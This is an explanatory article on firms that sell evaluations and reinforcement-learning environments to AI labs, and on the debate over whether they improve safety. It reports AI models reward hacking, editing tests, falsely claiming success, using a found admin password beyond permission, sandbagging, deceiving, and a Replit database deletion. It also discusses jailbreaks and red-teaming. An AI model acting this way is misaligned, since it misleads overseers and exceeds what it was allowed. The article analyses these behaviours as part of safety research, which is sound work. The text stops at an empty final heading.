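# Companies that sell evaluations and reinforcement-learning environments to AI labs, and whether they improve safety

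## What are these companies, and why is their value for safety disputed?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies, known as frontier labs or simply labs, train the world's most capable AI models. They buy some of their tests, simulated training tasks and related software from smaller suppliers. Some of these suppliers have founders or staff who took up the work because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Supporters think these products make models behave better and help reveal dangers before release. Critics think they mostly help labs build stronger models sooner. Many of these critics also fear a catastrophe, so people within the AI safety field disagree about whether the suppliers' work improves safety.

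Much of what these companies sell is used for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The model attempts these tasks in an environment, a simulated workplace or system where it can act. The blogger andersonbcdefg, in *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, compares an environment to a sandbox whose software tracks its state, prompts the model to act and scores the result. The grader, which assigns the score, may be a program, another model or a person.

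Suppose the environment is a copy of a sales database, and the task is to remove a duplicate order. The model searches the records and deletes an order, and a small program checks what is left. The lab runs many such attempts and each time changes the numbers inside the model a little, so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the program only counts the remaining orders, a model that deletes any one order gets full marks, and training reinforces this as much as deleting the duplicate. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score from the grader without doing the work the task was meant to require.

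An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. It can use the same database, task and grader as a training environment, but the lab only records the score and doesn't use it to change the model. The founder of Ocarina Labs, a young company that builds test worlds for AI models, went back and forth over whether its product was a testing tool or a training environment, and concluded that there was no difference. The scoring rule that shows a model failed a medical-emergency check also works as the reward for training the model to pass it, so a founder who sets out to sell evaluations may end up selling training material.

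Reinforcement-learning (RL) environments are expensive. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, call them central to how labs train their models. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though this doesn't show how much it actually spent. According to andersonbcdefg, labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for working copies of office software such as Salesforce, which companies use to keep customer records.

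### Four kinds of supplier

The companies in dispute are usually called "safety-adjacent." The term applies when a product's makers present it as helping safety, or a company's founders came from the safety field, but nobody has established that the safety benefit is real. Because the term describes the state of the evidence, a safety-adjacent company may still turn out to be very useful.

Some of these suppliers test for dangerous capabilities. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, whose work figures in the testing incidents of 2026, tests how far a model can get with cyberattacks. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them. Apollo operated for a time under fiscal sponsorship, using an established charity's legal status, and then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. *The case for AGI safety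 products*, a personal post from inside Apollo that accompanied the announcement, supports such a move by arguing that some tools both improve safety and earn money, and that the two incentives align well enough in at least some cases. The post makes this claim for systems that can automate AI safety research, for instance by running projects that would take an expert six months or more, and makes it less confidently for anything stronger.

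Red-teaming and robustness firms, such as Gray Swan AI and Haize Labs, attack models, mainly to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. They sell labs their findings or a defence.

Another kind of company builds situations in which a model may misbehave. Sandbox AI advertises automatically generated worlds that draw out deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but it is still raising the money to ship its first set. Andon Labs is much further along. According to Ocarina Labs, it makes about four benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing models) a year by hand for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In Andon's best-known benchmark, Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

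Other companies sell environments and training data for general use, and are linked to safety through their founders' backgrounds. They include Calaveras and Mechanize. Mechanize, which former Epoch AI staff founded to speed up the automation of work, is the most disputed.

A supplier's ownership can matter to labs as much as its product. Scale AI, a large data supplier with no special roots in the safety field, still produces evaluations but lost much of its business with the labs after part of its team moved to Meta. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the other labs wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they demand most. A safety-adjacent supplier that sold a large stake to one lab could expect to lose business from the others too.

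### How the argument began

The founding of Mechanize in 2025 set off a dispute on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the safety field argues in public. The dispute prompted a founder of Coordinal Research, a young organisation that hopes to automate safety research, to ask a general question in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025). A company is "net positive" in this sense if it reduces the total risk from AI more than it adds to it.

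The founder had wavered for three years and had heard an objection to every plan. People said that an evaluation company does the labs' own work for them and makes them look safer than they are. They said that someone would eventually solve jailbreaks, which were never the core problem, and that automated research was just capability work under another name. Sometimes the same person said the opposite a month later. The founder also argued that outside cybersecurity and evaluations, it is hard to find a market that is both important for safety and large enough to support a company, and this has held up fairly well. The post lists environments for end-to-end RL, and even evaluations of how well AI can do AI research, among the products that might do net harm whatever the founder's intentions.

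Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought that almost all startups do good because they solve problems that people will pay to have solved. In his view, the few harmful ones bet on building very powerful general AI or on using AI to speed up AI research. But he saw a reason why people from the safety field would keep starting companies of this kind. Unlike other founders, they expect such technology to arrive, and if they try to make money from that knowledge, these are the bets that would pay off.

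Other commenters tried to distinguish helpful companies from harmful ones. One first claimed that every for-profit company started by safety-minded people had done net harm, then withdrew this as too general and limited the claim to companies that build general-purpose frontier models. Another sorted companies by field and counted those working on evaluations, security, alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as good, with Gray Swan as an example. Sorting by field does little to settle the dispute, though, because evaluation companies come first in the founder's list of complaints.

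The argument resumed in November 2025 under Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, which the BlueDot Stories podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* describes as one of the field's most ambitious talent pipelines. He argued that the safety field gives its prestige to researchers and so drives away people who could build organisations. He wrote that mentor applications at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. More organisations, he argued, would give these applicants places to work. Kidd called the piece a set of hot takes that lacked the substantiation he would have liked, and disclosed that he is a founder himself.

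Habryka answered that the field does not have "the forces of the market on our side". An ordinary founder who misjudges what is useful finds out quickly, because customers stay away. Nobody pays directly for a lower chance of catastrophe, so a safety founder gets no such correction and has to rely on their own understanding of the problem. Habryka wrote that encouraging young people who lack that understanding leads by default to someone making "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments that get sold to big labs". He guessed that such companies make things largely worse, though he was not confident of this, and he was fairly confident that they do not make things much better.

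One commenter agreed that such environments are a poor use of time for people who know the field deeply, but thought they still lower risk because they can train models to lie and overstep less often. The reply was that a few designs might do this, but most would just make models more helpful and serve as general training data.

Kidd answered that he knew of only two RL dataset startups that had come out of the safety field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. He was sure there were other startups that detract from safety.

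The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Habryka's prediction was about what new and inexperienced founders would do if people encouraged them, and a count of existing organisations is little help in testing it. The 150 must also be a very mixed group, since Kidd's examples of success include charities, training programmes and policy institutes that could never have sold an environment. Kidd also counted Pattern Labs and Apollo, which both test models for labs, as successes, but anyone who doubts the value of commercial testing would put them on the other side of the ratio.

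Habryka accepted the figure of two but argued that one should not expect many sellers yet, because selling environments had only very recently become highly profitable. He offered to bet that there would be many more within one to two years, but he did not specify a number or a stake, or define what would count as coming out of the safety field. In the same exchange he offered another bet, on how a handful of organisations that Kidd admired would have turned out after five years. For that bet he did propose judges, a panel of trusted outsiders.

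### The count a year later

The window for the bet on environment companies runs from November 2026 to November 2027, so it has not quite opened, but the market has already filled up. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* describes dozens of environment companies in twelve months. Chakra sells training tasks to labs and has an interest in making its rivals look interchangeable, though nobody seems to dispute that there are many of them. Ocarina Labs lists eight companies in related businesses that the startup accelerator Y Combinator funded across two batches in 2026. One sells RL environments, one sells RL training data, and the others work on areas such as test data and monitoring deployed systems.

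No systematic count of founders from the safety field seems to exist. Of two young companies, Sandbox AI qualifies by its own description, and Ocarina Labs perhaps does, since its founder draws on material from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. In a comment on Kidd's post, a reader who was exploring a startup asked for help working out whether an environment business could be set up to do real good. Habryka was right that money would draw sellers in, but it is still unclear whether many of them would come from the safety field.

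Calls to found companies have continued. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Startups* cites roughly $190 billion of venture capital around AI in 2025. It also notes that one young company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest safety grantmakers give away in a year. *Don't default to nonprofit* adds that a company can grow without waiting for approval from a small circle of trusted grantmakers. The old doubt came up again in the LessWrong version of *AI Safety Needs Startups*, which responds to a sceptic who would want very strong proof of integrity from any safety startup because so many had failed before. The author replied that there are too few examples to call this a pattern, but conceded that the strongest example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now pushes the frontier forward.

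### What would settle it

Whether these companies improve safety depends on three questions, and a supplier can do well on one and badly on another, so counting companies cannot settle the dispute.

An environment that penalises lying may make a model more honest. It may also make the model better at long office tasks, or teach it to recognise when it is being graded. The lab chooses how to use the product, so the seller's intentions do not determine which of these effects it has, and outsiders seldom see the result.

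One dispute is over whether being paid by labs makes suppliers less independent. In a LessWrong comment that put the critics' case as strongly as he could, Alexandre Variengien observed that labs can choose which evaluators to work with, how much access to grant, which tests to run and which findings to publish. An evaluator that depends on the next contract has reason to be agreeable. Andon Labs, in its advice to other founders, describes suppliers as having more leverage, because there is so little competition in safety work that a customer who walks away has nowhere else to go. Both accounts could be true of different suppliers. A company with the only good test for some danger can risk displeasing a lab, unlike one that sells yet another imitation of Salesforce.

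A supplier's effect on safety also depends on what would have happened without it. Kidd thought it relatively hard for a safety startup to do significant harm, given how much effort the whole economy already puts into making AI more capable, though he wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras might be exceptions. His reasoning has some force in a crowded market, where a lab that cannot buy an environment from one company will buy something similar from another. But it also reduces the good that a supplier can claim. If a rival would have sold the lab the same honesty test a month later, the first supplier's contribution was to get the test to the lab a month sooner.

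## What do they sell, and how does a lab use it?

Suppliers mostly sell software that a lab runs on its own machines, where the supplier can't see what happens to it. Less often, they sell a service in which they get access to a model, test it and write a report. The fullest public account of the trade comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed nine people and got written answers from nine more, drawn from environment startups, frontier labs and newer, smaller labs. The respondents are anonymous and some sell environments, so the prices they quoted are informed but unaudited estimates.

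### Tasks and graders

The smallest thing a lab can buy is a single task, which is a written instruction and a grader. For a maths problem with a known answer, the grader can be a short program that compares the model's answer with the right one. Professional work is harder to score. SemiAnalysis reports that labs bring in doctors, lawyers and finance professionals, often through contractor firms such as Mercor and Surge, to design tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn points. When a program can't judge the answer, these experts may write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model can use to grade it.

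In August 2026 Halluminate, a nine-person company that sells finance environments to labs, published the results of seven frontier models on 88 tasks drawn from anonymised private-equity deals. In one task, the model received 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings, and had to mark up a contract while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best model averaged 51%. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that the models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that later messages had replaced. Halluminate builds its training environments around gaps like these, so the benchmark also helps it work out which environments to sell.

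### Copies of websites and offices

An environment for office work is usually a working copy of some program, filled with invented data. It often comes in a container, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, so a lab can start thousands of identical copies at once. In Barber and Denain's example, a copy of Airbnb, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. It reads a structured description of the page and replies with clicks and typed text, and the grader checks its answer. Once the site works, adding another task takes little work, and one site may support hundreds.

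SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser for a user. OpenAI pays for each copy once and can reuse it to train later models. It also keeps the records of earlier runs and uses them in other stages of training. Suppliers can combine several copies to make the work more realistic. For example, a model might be writing code in an editor when it receives a request for a different feature on a simulated version of Slack, the workplace chat program.

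Plato, a San Francisco startup, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that labs use these simulations both to train models and to test them. Plato scores how a model reached its result, including whether it followed the rules, as well as the result itself. The company claims that this stops models from gaming the grader, but no outside test of that claim seems to exist.

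### Coding and research environments

Coding environments are the most sought after, according to SemiAnalysis, and builders can make many of them automatically. They usually start with a pull request, which is a change that a programmer has proposed to a software project, and the tests that came with it. The builder restores the project to its state before the change and gives the model a description of the problem. The grader then runs the tests on the model's code.

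SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, started with about 450,000 pull requests. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's fix, and if the fix made every failing test pass without breaking any others. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the starting number. SWE-smith, another public project, plants bugs in working code and keeps only those that make a test fail.

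A lab can do this itself with public code. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Private code is harder to get, and SemiAnalysis believes some buyers have acquired defunct startups just to turn their code into environments.

In research environments, the model carries out a machine-learning experiment. In one public example, the nanoGPT speedrun, the model has to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as it can, so grading requires little more than timing the run. Google DeepMind's researchers have taken a particular interest in machine-learning tasks. Labs need less outside help with these tasks than with accounting or law, because their own staff are the experts.

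### Cyber ranges, attack data and behavioural tests

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers with deliberate weaknesses. The model typically starts with limited access to one machine and must reach another, where a file holds a secret string of text called a flag. A model that produces the flag has almost certainly broken in, which makes grading easy. Some ranges also give points for intermediate steps, such as finding a password or taking over a second machine, so the tester can see how far a failed attack got. A specialist such as Irregular may run the test on an unreleased model, or the lab may run the range on its own machines. A lab could also reward the model for finding the flag during training, and the model would then practise breaking into networks.

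Red-teaming firms deliver a collection of attacks, with the model's replies and a note of which rule each reply broke. Staff, hired outsiders or other models write the attacks. The lab can repeat them on its next model as a test, train the model to refuse them, or use them to build a separate filter that blocks similar requests. But training on the attacks makes them a less reliable test, because the model may learn to refuse those particular prompts and still comply with new ones.

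In a behavioural test, the supplier builds a situation in which a model would benefit from misconduct. For example, a model might have to make a program pass its tests and find that it can edit them. The supplier delivers the scenario and a grader that checks the finished work and looks for misconduct, and the main result is how often the model cheated. It is easy to establish whether the model edited a file, but it takes judgement to decide whether it meant to mislead with a half-true progress report, so the grader for that is often another model reading a record of the attempt. Apollo's work on deception and the worlds that Sandbox AI hopes to sell are of this kind. If a lab trains on these scenarios, it deducts reward for the misconduct that the grader notices.

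### Hosting and training software

Some companies sell software for building environments and leave the tasks to others. HUD's software turns an ordinary program, such as a game or a spreadsheet, into an environment. As SemiAnalysis explains, it puts the program in a container and adds a server that translates the model's commands into clicks and keystrokes, then returns what the program shows next. The software also records every step, and these records can later serve as training data.

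Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, which aims to be a single public source of environments. The company publishes its own environments openly, while most competitors keep theirs closed and sell them under exclusive contracts. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, two Prime Intellect staff members describe how the company also helps customers with post-training, which trains a model for particular work after it has learned from large amounts of text. A hub like this can host an honesty test as easily as a coding task, and people who can't afford a contract with a supplier can use both.

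### One invoice, used as a test and for training

Suppose a simulated office holds an invoice for $1,200 that should be for $1,020, and an email from the customer explains the mistake. The model has to find the email, open the accounts and correct the amount. When it stops, the grader checks the final record and scores the attempt 1 if the invoice is right and nothing else has changed, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because its words and actions are partly random, and two succeed.

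If this is a test, the pass rate is 2/8, or 25%, and the model does not change. With only eight attempts at one task, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 65%, so a careful tester would run more attempts or average over many tasks.

If this is training, the lab passes the same eight scores to a learning algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which compares attempts at the same task with one another. In its simplest form, each attempt gets an "advantage", its own reward minus the average reward of the group:

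advantage = reward − mean reward

The mean here is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 0.25. Each success therefore has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm then works out, for every attempt, which small change to the model's weights (the numbers inside it) would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies each change by the advantage and averages the results:

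change in weights = step size × average of (advantage × direction that makes the attempt more likely)

The two successful attempts have positive advantages, so the update adjusts the weights to make the model somewhat more likely to do what it did in them, such as reading the email before opening the accounts. The other six have negative advantages, so the update makes the model less likely to do what it did in those. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 here, which rescales the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. It also limits how far one update can move the model.

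Subtracting the mean makes a rare success count for more. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +0.875, but if seven succeed, each has an advantage of only +0.125. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain found that buyers therefore care a great deal about difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and about a 73% chance in 64.

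A good test can be useless for training. If a model fails all eight attempts to break into a simulated power company, the result is reassuring to the tester, but a learning algorithm can't use eight scores of zero to improve the model. Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. One interviewee suggested that a lab might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that its environments have to double in complexity roughly every six to eight months to stay useful.

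Labs can also use the invoice task for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate one of the two successful attempts. This needs only one good example, whereas GRPO needs both successes and failures to compare. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

An employee of one environment company estimated that customers ask for reinforcement-learning environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. This is one person's impression, and it is little evidence about specialist testers such as Apollo, but it suggests that general environment companies mainly sell products for training. Some sellers don't know how customers use their products. Barber and Denain asked one founder whether labs were running reinforcement learning or collecting good examples for models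 to imitate, and the founder thought the question would be hard to answer.

### Who buys, and at what price

At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Their prices vary widely.

| What the lab pays for | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
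| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, which is more than most tasks cost. If that is right, a lab that buys bad tasks because they are cheaper will waste more on computing than it saves on the tasks. Mechanize sells coding tasks, so it has an interest in persuading labs to pay for good ones, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

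Because labs pay a premium for exclusivity, a useful honesty test may reach only one of the companies that need it. A supplier would need four or five ordinary customers to earn what one exclusive customer pays, and most suppliers have at most three, so they earn more by selling to a single lab. Larger suppliers have more reason to sell the same product repeatedly. According to Inc. Russia, which relayed a TechCrunch report in August 2026, the data company Micro1 keeps 80–90% of revenue as gross margin on data it can sell to several customers.

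The three largest buyers purchase in different ways, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic is often a new company's first customer, sometimes advises it on how to build environments, and probably works with more than a dozen suppliers at a time. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic wants many sellers to compete so that prices fall. OpenAI seems to use fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying, and the company has less need for copies of office software because Google owns Docs, Sheets and Drive.

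Other buyers have joined them. The chipmaker Nvidia paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for expert data to train its Nemotron models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Some of those firms also supply environments to Chinese labs, but the estimate covers a much broader category and gives no separate figure for environments.

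Buyers worry most about reward hacking. A coding model may search the internet for the solution, or look at a later version of the project where the bug is already fixed. A founder told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Suppliers may also ask a second expert to solve a task without seeing the answer, to show that a task the model always fails can be solved. Many products don't meet buyers' standards, and one lab researcher complained of sellers who have an AI model produce a buggy, unusable copy of a website. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement-learning researcher at Google, telling sellers: "Researchers don't want your broken RL environments because they will make our models worse."

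The Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) reported in November that Chinese buyers have become stricter too (*AI 数据公司凶猛*, 2026). They now calculate what they get for their money, compare models trained with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. They are careful because the data is expensive. A recording of a user's actions in an app can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $400), and a complete record of a piece of office work about 10,000 yuan.

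Labs also build a good deal themselves, which saves them the supplier's profit and keeps their training priorities secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been building substantially more in-house. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* that all the big labs build environments in-house but also look to suppliers because the work is so complex. Her firm later led an investment in Deeptune, an environment company. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, by the industry commentator seanzcai, says that some labs keep their own environments and have suppliers provide packaged tasks and data to a set specification. The option of building in-house also limits what a supplier can charge for an ordinary office task.

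### How much money is involved?

The report that Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion comes from a single article in The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'*. The article describes how labs teach models to use software such as Salesforce, Zendesk (customer support) and Cerner (health records). Later mentions, including TechCrunch's, credit that article and add no independent evidence.

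Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower estimate. It put Anthropic's spending across coding and computer-use suppliers in the tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would come to $450 million, less than half the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed. Wing is an investor in Bespoke Labs, one of the sellers (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and would gain from a large estimate, so its low one deserves some weight. The gap between the figures may partly arise because Wing's estimate covers only two kinds of environment.

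Either amount would be small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). At that rate, $1 billion a year on environments would equal less than 6% of its compute and infrastructure spending, though that spending also covers running models for customers.

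Suppliers' revenues have grown quickly. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that four of the top five US labs with closed models were paying customers, and that the company's annualised revenue had passed the middle of the eight-figure range, which suggests around $50 million. Fleet, which sells copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel, went from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million in less than a year, according to one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four. This can overstate annual revenue, because customers may buy an environment once and keep it, so a large order in one quarter may not be repeated in the next.

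Mercor is far bigger, but it sells much else besides environments. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor pays around two-thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires. In July it agreed to buy Deeptune, and in November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. The small specialist companies now compete with firms that can put hundreds of experts on a project.

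None of these figures separate out cyber ranges, red-teaming or tests of deception. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected growth mainly in coding and office work, and the environment companies with known revenues sell finance tasks and copies of business software. Work specifically on safety is probably a small share of the trade, but nobody seems to have measured it.

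## When is a safety product really a capability product?

Habryka expected labs to use most safety-adjacent environments as ordinary training data, which would make their models more generally capable. His example was a company that builds an environment for navigating Wikipedia and promises that training in it will help safety by reducing hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). He considered such a product straightforward capabilities work. But he called the work on these environments high-variance, and wanted to look more closely at a few designs built around monitoring to see how good or bad they would be.

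He did not say how the Wikipedia environment would work, but presumably the model would get a question, follow links through a copy of the encyclopedia and answer, and a program would compare its answer with the correct one. This would teach a model to search well, read long articles and combine facts from several pages. Those skills would help a model check a student's essay or research how to attack a power company.

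Whether the model also learns to admit ignorance depends on the grader. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model that can't find the answer should then guess, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I couldn't find it" earns nothing. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs a point. If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns on average

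p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above 0.5, so the model scores higher on average by admitting ignorance whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. Both versions could have the same pages, questions and sales pitch. A lab that runs the software on its own machines can replace the second rule with the first.

### Would a lab with no interest in safety still buy it?

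If a lab that cared only about revenue would still buy a product, there is some reason to suspect that the product mainly makes models more useful.

Such a lab would certainly buy the Wikipedia environment. It would buy almost anything that makes a model more accurate, because customers pay for correct answers. Accuracy can still prevent harm, since a model that gets drug doses right will hurt fewer patients. But labs already have a strong commercial reason to improve accuracy, so a founder who sells products that improve it can't claim much credit for lowering the risk of catastrophe.

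Products that restrain a model are harder to judge. Suppose an AI agent has to install a software update but lacks permission. It could stop and report this, or use an administrator's password it found in an old email. A grader that checks only whether the update was installed gives full marks for using the password, while a restraint environment gives them for stopping and truthfully reporting that the job isn't done.

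The revenue-minded lab may well buy this environment too, because few companies want an agent that takes passwords without permission. *The case for AGI safety products* cites a database deletion at Replit, a coding platform, as a small version of the failures that safety researchers had predicted and that ordinary customers now run into. The post compares the possible market to computer security, which it puts at about 5–10% of the size of the IT market. An alignment tax is what a lab gives up to make a model safe. Here the safer model is worth more, which a reader's comment under the post calls a "negative alignment tax".

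For restraint products, then, the question about the imaginary lab is misleading, because it shows whether a product needs safety-minded buyers but not what the product does to a model. A lab that wants only to please customers could still end up with a model that oversteps less often. The LessWrong commenter who defended these environments also argued that current models write insecure code and falsely claim success so often that catching one doing it reveals little about its motives. If training removed most of the careless cases, the remaining ones would be more suspicious, and labs could set their monitors to raise the alarm sooner.

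Commercial demand for training against misconduct is weakest where customers don't notice the misconduct. A customer whose update works seldom asks how the agent installed it, so a lab that trains only against what customers complain about has little reason to pay for scenarios in which an agent takes a shortcut that works and goes undetected. A supplier that insists on including those scenarios probably adds something the market would not have produced otherwise.

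Tests of dangerous skills are the easiest to misuse. The imaginary lab would want a cyber range, because finding flaws in software is a programming skill that customers pay for. It could use the range to measure progress and then train on it. A lab worried about catastrophe might buy the same range to find out whether its model was too dangerous to release, so you can't tell from the purchase how a lab intends to use it.

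A lab may also buy a safety test because a good score makes the lab look responsible. It would then prefer a test that its next model will pass anyway. Public concern about safety creates demand for such tests, but they don't necessarily make anything safer.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for tests of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method doesn't depend on what a benchmark's makers say it measures.

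They began with a table of scores that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as school maths and medical questions. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test would not count for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. The weights in this combination form the first principal component, and they give each model a single number:

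capability score = w₁ × (rescaled score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (rescaled score on test 12)

This number captured about 71% of the variation in the table. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with less than a hundredth of the parameters, scored −7.56.

The last step was to rank the models by capability score and again by safety benchmark score, then calculate how well the two rankings agree. This rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If three models rank first, second and third in capability but second, third and first in safety, the correlation is −0.5. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

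| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate science questions (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
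| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to make it break its rules | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability and the computing power spent on training. They suggested that these may be the benchmarks that test what a model knows rather than how it behaves. More capable models did better on ETHICS because they know more about what people consider wrong, but they were also more inclined to flatter users.

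The TruthfulQA result supports Habryka's view of products like the Wikipedia environment. A lab could raise its "truthfulness" score just by training a bigger model, so a higher score is poor evidence that anyone worked on honesty. The trait may still be valuable. But if a benchmark measures something desirable and capable models do well on it, ordinary progress will probably supply it, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. The correlation also doesn't establish what caused the scores. Labs with more computing power may also put more work into safety training, in which case capability and truthfulness scores would rise together.

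A benchmark can track capability across models and still be useful for work on a single model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities that a model gives and what turns out to be true. It is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The Brier score combines calibration error and refinement. Calibration error is low when, for example, the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Refinement is low when the model is highly accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of its calibration term had a correlation of only 0.20. A lab that reports a better Brier score than its rival may therefore just have a more accurate model. The score can still help a researcher compare two calibration methods on the same model.

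A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good either. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. WMDP's strongly negative correlation means that it is almost a capability test with the scoring reversed. Ren and colleagues reasonably judged it hard to use for safetywashing, because a lab can't improve its score by making the model more capable. But a lab that wanted its model to have the dangerous knowledge could train it to answer WMDP's biology questions correctly, which would lower its safety score.

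A larger problem is that this method doesn't test Habryka's objection. The correlations show whether more capable models score higher on a benchmark, but Habryka is worried about how training on a product changes a model's capability. To measure that, a lab would train two copies of the same model, one with the environment and one without it, and test both for capability and honesty. Some Chinese buyers already make such comparisons, so part of the evidence may exist inside labs.

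### What later studies found

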